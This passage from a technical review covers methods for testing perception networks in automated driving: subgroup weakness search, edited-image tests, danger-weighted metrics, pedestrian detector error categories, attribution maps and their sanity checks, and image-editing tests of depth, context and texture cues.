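Automatic methods work on existing images and don't need attribute labels. One approach groups failures whose embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images) are close together. This can reveal weaknesses nobody listed in advance, but someone has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

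*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of attributes. The vision-language model CLIP, which measures how well a text fits an image, tags each cropped image of a pedestrian with attributes such as "dark clothing". A search algorithm, SliceLine, then ranks groups of pedestrians that share one or two attributes by error rate and group size.

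Wrong tags dilute a weakness because they mix other people into the subgroup. To correct for this, the team checked 60 images per tag by hand and estimated the true error rate as

e = (q × e₁ − (1 − p) × e₀) / (p + q − 1)

where e₁ is the error rate among tagged pedestrians, e₀ is the rate among the others, and p and q are the shares of correct tags in these two groups. With p = 0.8, q = 0.9, e₁ = 20% and e₀ = 10%, the corrected rate is about 23%.

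The table shows some of the weakest subgroups, with corrected error rates. The team had removed pedestrians who appear very small.

| Network and dataset | Subgroup | Pedestrians | Error rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Occluded, not blurry | 319 | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Dark clothing, not blurry | 508 | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% | 1.5% |
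| SETR, Cityscapes | Dark skin | 997 | 5.9% | 1.5% |

These subgroups are good candidates for a confirmation test, but weak evidence on their own. "Not blurry" appears in all five of the weakest BDD100K subgroups, although sharp images should be easier. Only 48% of the "not blurry" tags were correct, compared with 71% of the "blurry" tags. Correcting for these errors means dividing any observed difference between the two groups by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which makes it about five times as large.

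On Cityscapes, only 55% of the "dark skin" tags were correct. With the listed group sizes, the corrected rates imply 72 errors among dark-skinned adults but 59 among all dark-skinned pedestrians, which is impossible. The correction formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the tested network, but a dark, low-contrast image could mislead both. The Cityscapes test combined the training and validation images, so SETR had probably trained on most of them, which may explain the low average error. A possible difference in performance by skin colour is serious enough to justify labelling a new sample by hand.

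The method did better on CelebA, a collection of portraits with known attributes, where the task was to recognise that an image shows a person. The tested network failed on 69% of women wearing hats. The estimate from CLIP's tags alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three embedding methods, including DOMINO, whose top group contained 64% of all the network's misses, under descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". The comparison favours their own method because it measures success by agreement with the predefined attributes. An embedding search is still worth running as a check on the list of attributes.

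### Semantic tests with edited images

A test set may contain no green truck. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) generates such missing cases with an image-editing model. The test starts with a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 m ahead in the same lane. The editing model then varies features that should not affect the correct behaviour, such as the vehicle's colour and type or the background.

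A vision-language model compares the original with each edited image that caused a failure and describes the differences. The method groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones for the next round. This narrows "colour" to particular colours, including teal, which was not on the original list.

The driving experiment tested a network that outputs steering and acceleration from simulated camera images, so its results do not measure a detector's recall. For each requirement, the team took 100 images on which the network behaved correctly and edited each one ten times per feature. With a vehicle close ahead, the network violated the requirement in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green vehicles in general, so the effects are not additive. For a requirement not to steer left,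 changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic light poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

Mozumder and colleagues report an average failure rate of 16.3%, excluding combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round. Some failures may be false. Classifiers found the situation named in the requirement in only 91.3% of the edited driving images, although the team's manual inspection suggests that the classifiers were too strict. The result for green is far too large to be explained by false failures, but the result for trucks is less certain. The editing itself could also disturb the network, which a tester could measure by having the editing model repaint vehicles in their original colour.

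### Weighting errors by distance and time

Distance is the simplest measure of danger. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues tested a segmentation network on 1,196 simulated pedestrians between 2 and 120 m away and found that IoU fell roughly linearly with distance. They proposed reporting the largest distance up to which every pedestrian reaches a minimum IoU. This distance was 33 m for a minimum IoU of 0.5 and 54 m for a minimum of 0.15.

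An engineer can compare such a distance directly with a braking distance. However, the figure depends on the single worst pedestrian, so adding test images can only shorten it. A report should therefore state how many pedestrians stood within the distance. The result also comes from one simulated town in constant daylight.

Distance alone does not account for movement, so time to collision divides it by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 50 km/h reaches a person standing 28 m ahead in two seconds, but takes 3.4 seconds to reach a cyclist who starts at the same distance and is riding ahead at 20 km/h. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that time-based measures need a threshold and treat only objects on a collision course as critical. A child standing at the kerb has no time to collision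 until they step onto the road. *EPSM* (2025) also considers how severe the collision would be.

Weights can also enter the IoU. In a relevance-weighted IoU, each pixel counts in proportion to the danger of an error there:

weighted IoU = w(TP) / (w(TP) + w(FP) + w(FN))

where w(·) is the total weight of the pixels in each group. Suppose a network correctly labels all 6,400 pixels of a pedestrian behind a fence 10 m away, but misses the 400 pixels of another in the lane 40 m ahead. The ordinary IoU is 94%. If pixels of the person in the lane count ten times as much, it falls to 62%. If each pedestrian's total weight is also independent of size, it is 9%. The ranking of networks can therefore depend on the weights, and a tester should fix them before seeing results.

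### Error categories for pedestrian detectors

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) uses categories instead of continuous weights. It divides pedestrians into five groups: clearly visible in the foreground, clearly visible in the background, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, and hidden by both. It divides false alarms into three groups: boxes of the wrong size, boxes slightly out of place, and "ghost detections" with no pedestrian nearby. Ghost detections are the most disruptive because they can make a car brake unnecessarily.

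The team trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four architectures, on pedestrian labels for Cityscapes. The table shows the log-average miss rate in percent, averaged over each architecture's 11 training runs. This rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false alarm levels between 0.01 and 1 per image, and lower is better. In the last column, only ghosts count as false alarms.

| Architecture | Standard test | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
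|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

MDLA-UP-34 is second best on the standard test but worst in the last column, while FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second. The confidence intervals of FPN-ResNet-50 and the leader overlap in that column, so the leader's advantage may be due to chance.

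Feifel and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold at which each detector would miss no foreground pedestrians. They found one for 37 of the 44 detectors, and the other seven each missed one of the 348 pedestrians. At these thresholds, even the best detector produced 0.48 ghosts per image, which a vehicle would have to filter out with tracking or other sensors.

The foreground category leaves out some of the people most at risk. It contains only clearly visible pedestrians, so someone stepping out from behind a parked car belongs to a different group. Pedestrians must also be at least 190 pixels tall in the image, which is the height of a 1.7 m adult at 22 m. A 1.1 m child reaches this height only at about 14 m and counts as background beyond that. A tester could avoid this height problem by using measured distances instead of pixels.

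### Do the weights depend on the planner?

Danger weights depend on assumptions about the planner, the software that decides where and how fast the vehicle drives. The 22 m limit assumes a speed of 30 km/h, a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a processing time of 0.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives about 45 m, or 25 m on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The planned route matters too, because a pedestrian in the side street on the left becomes relevant when the car turns left. An update to the planner could therefore change the score of an unchanged network.

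One approach is to include the planner in the test and count a perception error only if it changes what the vehicle does. Lyssenko and colleagues object that this requires a complete driving system, so it can't be used to test the perception network alone. It can also hide a weakness that the current planner tolerates.

It is better to base the weights on what is physically possible. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes methods that compute every position the vehicle and a pedestrian could reach within a given time, and treat the pedestrian as relevant if the two could meet. These methods need limits on speed and acceleration, but no prediction of the planner's choice. They are also cautious. A person running at 3 m/s covers 9 m in three seconds, so almost everyone on a nearby pavement counts as relevant.

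An unweighted score also makes an assumption, which is that every error is equally harmful. The practical solution is to publish each miss with its distance, speed and occlusion, so that another team can recompute the score for its own vehicle. If the ranking of two networks changes between plausible sets of weights, the test has not shown which one is safer.

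## Checking which parts of the image drive a prediction

Subgroup tests can show that a detector misses people in dark clothing, but they don't show which parts of the image it uses to detect other people. An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. Engineers usually display it as a heat map over the image.

The map shows where the evidence is, but not which of its features the network used. If a pedestrian's legs are highlighted, the network may have learned to recognise human legs, or it may respond to any pair of thin vertical shapes. The map also doesn't separate colour from shape or texture at the same spot. This matters even more for hyperspectral cameras, which record many wavelengths per pixel. In *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and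 Echanobe (2025) investigate how much the spectral information contributes in driving scenes, and point to doubts about the reliability of common attribution methods.

### Gradients and relevance

Convolutional networks turn an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids with high values wherever the network has detected a certain pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into one heat map:

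1. Run the network and take the score y of the class to be explained, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of y for every cell of every feature map, meaning how much y would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map A_k to get its weight α_k.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero.

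As formulas, with Z as the number of cells:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose one feature map responds to red rings and has a weight of 0.5 for "speed limit", and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 for rings and 0 for leaves gets a score of 2. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the method sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes, so the map leaves out evidence against the class.

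Grad-CAM is fast, but its maps are coarse. For the VGG network, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a finer map by passing the output score back through the network to the pixels. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

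If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) lists several variants of this rule, which differ for instance in how they treat negative contributions. A test report should name the variant used, because it affects the map.

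### Maps for boxes and fields of pixels

With a classifier, both methods start from the score of one class. A detector outputs many boxes, so the tester has to choose one and decide whether to explain its class, its position or both. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that Grad-CAM for a single box of the detector YOLOv3 highlights all objects of similar classes, because many detections share a feature map. Such a map is of little use for explaining the detection of one pedestrian in a group. A map computed from the class score also doesn't explain why the box ends where it does.

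Their method, D-RISE, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It adapts a masking technique that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had developed for classifiers in *RISE*:

1. Create 5,000 random masks by switching each cell of a 16 × 16 grid on or off with equal probability, then enlarging and shifting the grid.
2. Run the detector on the image under each mask.
3. For each masked image, find the output box most similar to the box to be explained.
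4. Add up all masks, each weighted by this similarity.

Regions that were visible whenever the detection survived end up with high values. The similarity is a product:

similarity = IoU of the boxes × cosine similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't compute it. The similarity is the product of the factors, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.36. One low factor makes the product low, so a mask that shifts the box lowers the similarity even if the class stays the same. By contrast, RISE and the similar method LIME mainly explain the class when applied to detectors, according to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024).

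Masking is slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, so the 500 Cityscapes validation images would take almost ten hours with YOLOv3. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that LRP needs only one backward pass per map.

D-RISE can produce a saliency map for an object that the detector missed. When YOLOv3 missed a backpack, the map for the correct box still highlighted the straps. This suggests that the detector had found useful features and lost the object in a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. A similar result for a missed pedestrian would be a reason to check the post-processing before collecting more training data.

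For a segmentation network, a map that explains a single pixel is rarely useful. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, instead explain the average probability of a class within a chosen region:

region score = Σ (M × p) / Σ M

where M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the probability of the class at each pixel. The region can be a whole pedestrian or only the legs that the network failed to label.

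Bird's-eye-view networks merge the images from several cameras into one top-down map of the surroundings. A tester would first have to find out how much each camera contributed to a prediction. Published tests of attribution on these networks are hard to find.

### From viewing to measuring

Looking at heat maps takes time, and two people may judge the same map differently. The inside-mask ratio turns the judgement into a number:

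ratio = share of attribution inside the object's mask / share of the image area the mask covers

A map that spreads its heat evenly has a ratio of 1. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the area share.

| Case | Attribution inside | Area covered | Ratio | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in a wide crop | 60% | 15% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Sign in a tight crop | 75% | 70% | 1.07 | 1.43 |

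The cyclist's pixels carry four times as much attribution as the average pixel. The sign's 75% share is higher than the cyclist's 60%, but it is almost no evidence that the sign drives the prediction, because even a map with no information would put 70% of its attribution there. The centred heat maps in the traffic sign audit were weak evidence for the same reason.

The ratio overstates how strongly the attribution is concentrated on very small objects. If a pedestrian covers 0.5% of the image and receives 5% of the attribution, the ratio is 10, although 95% of the attribution lies elsewhere. The tester should therefore report the share as well as the ratio. Coarse maps cause the opposite error. If a pedestrian is 16 pixels wide and straddles two columns of Grad-CAM cells, half of the attribution falls on the background even if the network used only the pedestrian.

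Objects also tend to appear near the centre of an image, where an attribution map may have high values for unrelated reasons. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video, therefore includes control maps that do not depend on the video's content. For a perception network, the tester can recompute the ratio with a map from a different image. If the image's own map scores 4 and the map from the other image scores 3, most of the result comes from where objects usually appear.

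A low ratio doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. D-RISE maps show detectors using ski poles to find skis and a tap to find a sink. The road under a car may also be legitimate evidence of the car's distance. Testers should decide in advance which surroundings are acceptable as evidence, and use low ratios to select images for closer inspection.

A high ratio can also be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that such scores don't separate how well a map matches human expectations from how faithfully it reflects the network. If the network relies on something outside the object but the attribution method highlights the object anyway, the map scores well even though it misrepresents what the network uses. Before using the ratio, a tester has to check whether the maps depend on the network at all.

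### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so its map should look different. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. The maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

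Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed. Results were mixed for a third group, including integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input. The signs of the scores changed, but the outline of the object stayed visible, so a viewer could mistake a random network's map for a meaningful one. For a common type of network, one variant of LRP is equivalent to the product of gradient and input, so LRP maps need the same check.

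Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces output much like some of these maps. Since many edges in an image lie on the object, a map that merely traces edges could also get a good inside-mask ratio.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. It uses composite images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation passes the check on these images. A tester should therefore repeat the check with their own network and images rather than rely on a published list of good methods.

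Composite images can also test localisation, because the tester knows where the evidence is. For example, a tester can arrange four sign crops in a square and compute the heatmap for the class of one sign. A heatmap that doesn't depend on the class puts about 25% of its heat on the right crop, and a perfect one puts 100% there. Dividing these shares by 25% gives ratios of 1 and 4. However, a grid of signs doesn't look like a street, so a method that passes this test could still fail on normal scenes.

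For detectors, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three networks and rated how much the maps changed, separately for each method. Higher scores are better:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

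They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. For Faster R-CNN, though, the method makes a large difference. The ratings come from visual inspection of only 15 detections, so they are a reason to run the check on every new detector but not a basis for ranking the three.

### Deleting, inserting and planting evidence

A map that changes with the weights can still be wrong about which pixels matter. The deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important and records how quickly the network's score falls. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues compared three methods with both tests on YOLOv3 and COCO images, and also recorded how often a map's hottest point lay on the object.

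| Method | Hottest point on object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE is best in every column, but on deletion it is only slightly ahead of the plain gradient, whose hottest point is often off the object. The deletion test also suits D-RISE, because both work by hiding parts of the image.

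Deletion and insertion can rank methods differently. In the segmentation benchmark by Sakib and colleagues, which uses everyday photographs, a method that masks grid regions did best on deletion and worst on insertion. Its insertion score on one dataset was 0.097, compared with 0.281 for a version of Grad-CAM. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion favours broad maps, and advise against ranking methods by it alone.

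They also blank out the highest-scored pixels outside the target region, which should change the region's score very little. For one gradient method, the average change was about ten times as large on DeepLabV3 as on the older FCN, so here too the quality of a map depends on the network.

Blanked-out images are unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the image is damaged rather than because useful evidence is missing. Suppose that hiding the 5% of pixels ranked highest by the map lowers a detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. If hiding random patches of the same size and shape lowers it to 0.4, the map's ranking is little better than random selection. A tester can also retrain the network on blanked-out images to make them familiar, but this tests a different network from the one in the vehicle.

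Planting a shortcut avoids part of this problem, because the tester knows what the network has learned. Petsiuk and colleagues placed a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images, and trained YOLOv3 on them. On unmarked test images, its average precision was a relative 11% and 13% below normal for the two classes and unaffected for the others. When a dot on the background made the network detect a hydrant, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The published results are examples and average maps, so they don't show how often someone who doesn't know about the dot would notice it.

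### The "Clever Hans" classifier

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method than deep networks. Its average precision for horses was 80.5%, close to a deep network's 81.6%, although its mean over all classes was much lower (60% against 72%).

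LRP maps showed that the two classifiers used different evidence. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner of the picture for the other classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed in years of using the dataset. The team confirmed the finding by editing images, which is a stronger test than any map. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier reported a horse.

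The test score could not reveal this because the test images had the same tags as the training images. A perception network could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, all its snow scenes came from one vehicle whose bonnet was visible in the frame.

Nobody can inspect a map for every image, so Lapuschkin and colleagues group the maps with a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
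2. Shrink all maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and write the links as a matrix W.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The number of eigenvalues close to zero, followed by a clear jump, indicates the number of separate groups.
5. Look at a few maps from each group.

For horses, the method found four groups: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed a flaw in the deep network that the team had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The developers had padded the pictures to squares by repeating the border pixels. This gave aeroplane pictures plain blue edges, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane.

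SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it works best for shortcuts tied to a fixed place in the image. If a network recognises pedestrians by the pole next to them, the highlighted area is in a different place in every street scene. Cropping each map to the detected box plus some surroundings before grouping should help. Petsiuk and colleagues aligned their maps in this way to average them, and so noticed the taps above the sinks. They also clustered COCO maps and found no suspicious groups. A shortcut that affects only a handful of images may not form a group.

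### Evaluations on driving networks

Most of these tests used everyday photographs. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to test whether a driving network uses the same evidence in a simulator as on a real road. It compared 2,126 real images from the KITTI driving dataset with simulated copies of the same scenes. One network predicted the steering angle, and another, YOLOP, marked the drivable area and the lane lines.

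For each image, an algorithm searches for a small, smooth change that moves the output to a target value. The size of the change at each pixel is the attribution map. A segmentation network then labels each pixel with a class such as road, building or sky. Averaging the attribution per pixel within each class gives a profile of 19 values, similar to an inside-mask ratio for every class. The distance between the profiles for real and simulated images measures how much the network's reliance on these classes differs between the two.

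For predictions of the drivable area, cars, poles and walls mattered more in the simulator than in reality, and buildings, fences and trucks mattered less. Such a list is more useful to a simulator developer than a pair of heat maps. It can also reveal differences that a comparison of outputs would miss, because two equal outputs may depend on different parts of the image.

The steering results are less convincing. The search counts as converged when it comes within 0.08 of its target, but in a sample of 50 runs the median gap was 0.40, so at least half of those maps show a change that did not have the intended effect. The thresholds for an acceptable distance come from the distances in a calibration set, so a pair that passes is no worse than usual for that set. Safaei and colleagues say the thresholds are not safety guarantees.

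Two detectors with the same task can also rely on different parts of an object. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), maps for cars 5 to 8 m away tend to highlight one corner for the LiDAR detector PointPillars and an L-shaped area for SECOND. The performance of PointPillars may therefore degrade more when another vehicle hides that corner. A tester could check this by removing the LiDAR points there.

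### Can a map support a safety argument?

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, argue that attribution maps are often the wrong type of evidence for safety standards, which require chains of cause and effect, measured effects of interventions and named root causes. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish between observing that two things occur together and knowing what happens when someone changes one of them. A method that only finds correlations cannot show what a change would do, however good its maps are. They accept correlational or language-based methods at four stages of development, and warn that causal methods can also give wrong answers.

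Others give explanations a larger role. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) review the field in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. They call explainability fundamental to meeting the requirements for AI in driving and count validation among its uses. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) use three case studies to argue that explanations make driving safer, but they also discuss the limits of current methods.

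Engineering practice lies between these positions. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview from the car parts supplier Continental, lists heat maps as plausibility checks. Schwalbe requires any method that produces evidence to be appropriate, known to work and correctly applied. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake whose networks provide no explanations for their outputs, although it describes explainability as particularly important for safety arguments.

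The objection by Priyadershi and colleagues applies most clearly to gradient maps. D-RISE does intervene, by hiding parts of the image and recording the effect. But even a good masking map identifies only regions of pixels, not a root cause such as "low contrast between clothing and background", so the engineer still has to work out what the network responded to.

Heatmaps are better at refuting a claim than at supporting it. If a map highlights a source tag and removing the tag changes the prediction, this is enough to disprove the claim that a classifier recognises horses by their appearance. A thousand maps that highlight the horse wouldn't prove the claim, because the network could be using the wrong feature within that region. In a safety case, maps can therefore document a search for shortcuts. If the search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the maps passed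 the randomisation test on the same network and how many planted shortcuts the same viewers found.

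## Checking feature use by changing the image

An attribution map may show that part of a detector's evidence for a stop sign lies on the pole, but not whether the detector would still find the sign without the pole. A tester can find out by removing the pole from the image and running the detector again. The team that found the source tag in the horse photographs confirmed this the same way. Editing can also separate properties that share the same pixels, such as a sign's colour and its shape.

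The procedure has four steps:

1. Name a feature and write down what should happen when it changes. Removing the pole should make no difference, whereas blanking the face of the sign should make the detector lose it.
2. Change only that feature, in many test images.
3. Make a control edit in a copy of each image, with the same tool and of the same size, that leaves the feature intact. For the pole, this could be repainting an equally large strip of background next to the sign.
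4. Compare the network's output under the two edits.

effect = score under the control edit − score under the feature edit

Suppose a detector finds 92% of 500 stop signs in the original images, 88% after the control edit and 74% after the pole is removed. Removing the pole accounts for 14 of the 18 points lost, and the other four come from the editing itself. If the detector finds 80 signs in only the control version of the two edited versions, and 10 in only the version without the pole, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the pole runs from about 10.5 to 17.5 points.

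### How networks judge distance from one image

A single image offers two main cues to the distance of a car. Distant cars look smaller, and the point where they touch the road is closer to the horizon. Each cue gives a formula for the distance Z:

from size: Z = f × H / h

from position: Z = f × Y / (y − y_h)

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y and y_h are the vertical image positions of the contact point and the horizon, measured downwards.

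In normal images the two cues agree, so a test score can't show which one a network uses. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, separated the cues to test four networks. They cut cars out of images from the KITTI driving dataset and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images, at one to three times the original distance.

| What changes with distance | Estimated distance |
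|---|---|
| Size and position (control) | Correct for three networks, too large for the fourth |
| Position only | Roughly correct, with some over- or underestimation |
| Size only | No change in any network |

The control matters here, because it shows that pasted cars as such don't confuse three of the four networks.

A network that relies on vertical position must account for the horizon's height in the image, which changes whenever the car pitches. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated pitch by cropping the images at different heights. All four networks underestimated the horizon's shift. In MonoDepth's depth maps, the horizon moved by only 0.71 pixels for every pixel of true shift.

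For a camera mounted 1.65 m above the ground with a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 30 m ahead touches the road about 40 pixels below the horizon. If braking tilts the camera down by 1°, everything in the image moves up by about 13 pixels. A network that ignores the tilt would estimate the car's distance as 44 m, and one that corrects 71% of the tilt would estimate 33 m. Both would overestimate the distance while the vehicle is braking for the car. Mounting the same camera at 2 m on a taller vehicle would have the opposite effect, reducing the estimate for a car at 30 m to about 25 m.

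MonoDepth also depends on the shadow beneath an object. When the team pasted an unfamiliar object, such as a fridge or a dog, onto the road, the network did not reliably detect it, and the depth map showed flat road in its place. Adding a black shadow underneath made the objects appear. In a follow-up with 60 backgrounds, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error, measured against a realistic car shape, below 10%. A white edge with similar contrast to the road did not work, so the edge has to be dark as well as strong. Most cars in KITTI have such a shadow, but a pale object under diffuse light might not.

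These networks are from 2019 or earlier. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the tests on DPT, a transformer-based network. DPT also uses the contact point, but depends on it less than the older networks do. It makes some use of size, is less affected by pitch, and detects the fridge even when the fridge has no shadow. DPT was trained on a larger and more varied collection of images, which may explain the improvement better than its architecture does. The tests are easy enough to run on any new depth network.

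### Removing objects from the scene

A segmentation network may label a surface as road partly because there are cars on it. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured such dependencies by erasing one object at a time and using a second network to fill the gap with plausible background (inpainting). They then counted how often the IoU of another class changed by more than a set threshold, in either direction. The images came from ADE20K, which contains indoor and outdoor photographs, including street scenes, but is not a driving dataset.

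Removing cars changed the IoU of road in 21% of the images and that of sidewalk in 22%. Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting artefacts can't be the cause, because most removals affected only a few classes, whereas artefacts should affect all of them. This argument is weaker for cars than for most objects, because cars are large and stand on the road, so any artefacts from removing them are right next to the road and sidewalk.

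Unedited photographs provide better evidence:

| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Also trained on images with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The original network's IoU for road is 18 points lower in photographs without cars. Training on edited images narrowed this gap to 14 points without harming the result for road in scenes with cars, which suggests that part of the gap came from relying on cars. Some of the gap may also exist because streets without cars are harder to segment for other reasons. The same training reduced the share of images affected by removing a car to 9% for road and 14% for sidewalk.

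The BRAVO challenge's outofcontext images test a similar dependence by replacing the surroundings instead of removing objects.

### Texture, shape and colour

The best-known result about feature use concerns classifiers of everyday photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) replaced the cat's texture in a photograph with elephant skin, and a standard ResNet-50 classified the image as an Indian elephant. From many such images, they concluded that convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet rely strongly on texture, while people rely on shape.

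Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the added "texture" also contained colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The test also measures only which of two conflicting cues a network follows, not how much it needs either.

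Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes. With the 6 × 6 grid, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

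They also measured how strong their edits were, which few studies do. The texture filter left about 52% of the texture, but 6 × 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. The shape edit was therefore much stronger, so comparing 80% with 28% exaggerates the importance of shape. Comparisons between networks under the same edit don't have this problem.

For driving scenes, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, tested trained segmentation networks on two altered versions of Cityscapes. One version smooths colours within regions but keeps the edges between them, which removes most texture. The other divides each image into 32 irregular cells and fills each with a random piece of the same image, which removes most large shapes. These are the mIoU results:

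| Network | Original | Texture removed | Shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (CNN) | 80.2 | 17.9 | 34.6 |
| Mask2Former with a CNN backbone | 80.8 | 21.1 | 32.1 |
| Mask2Former with a transformer backbone | 83.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 81.9 | 39.2 | 40.0 |

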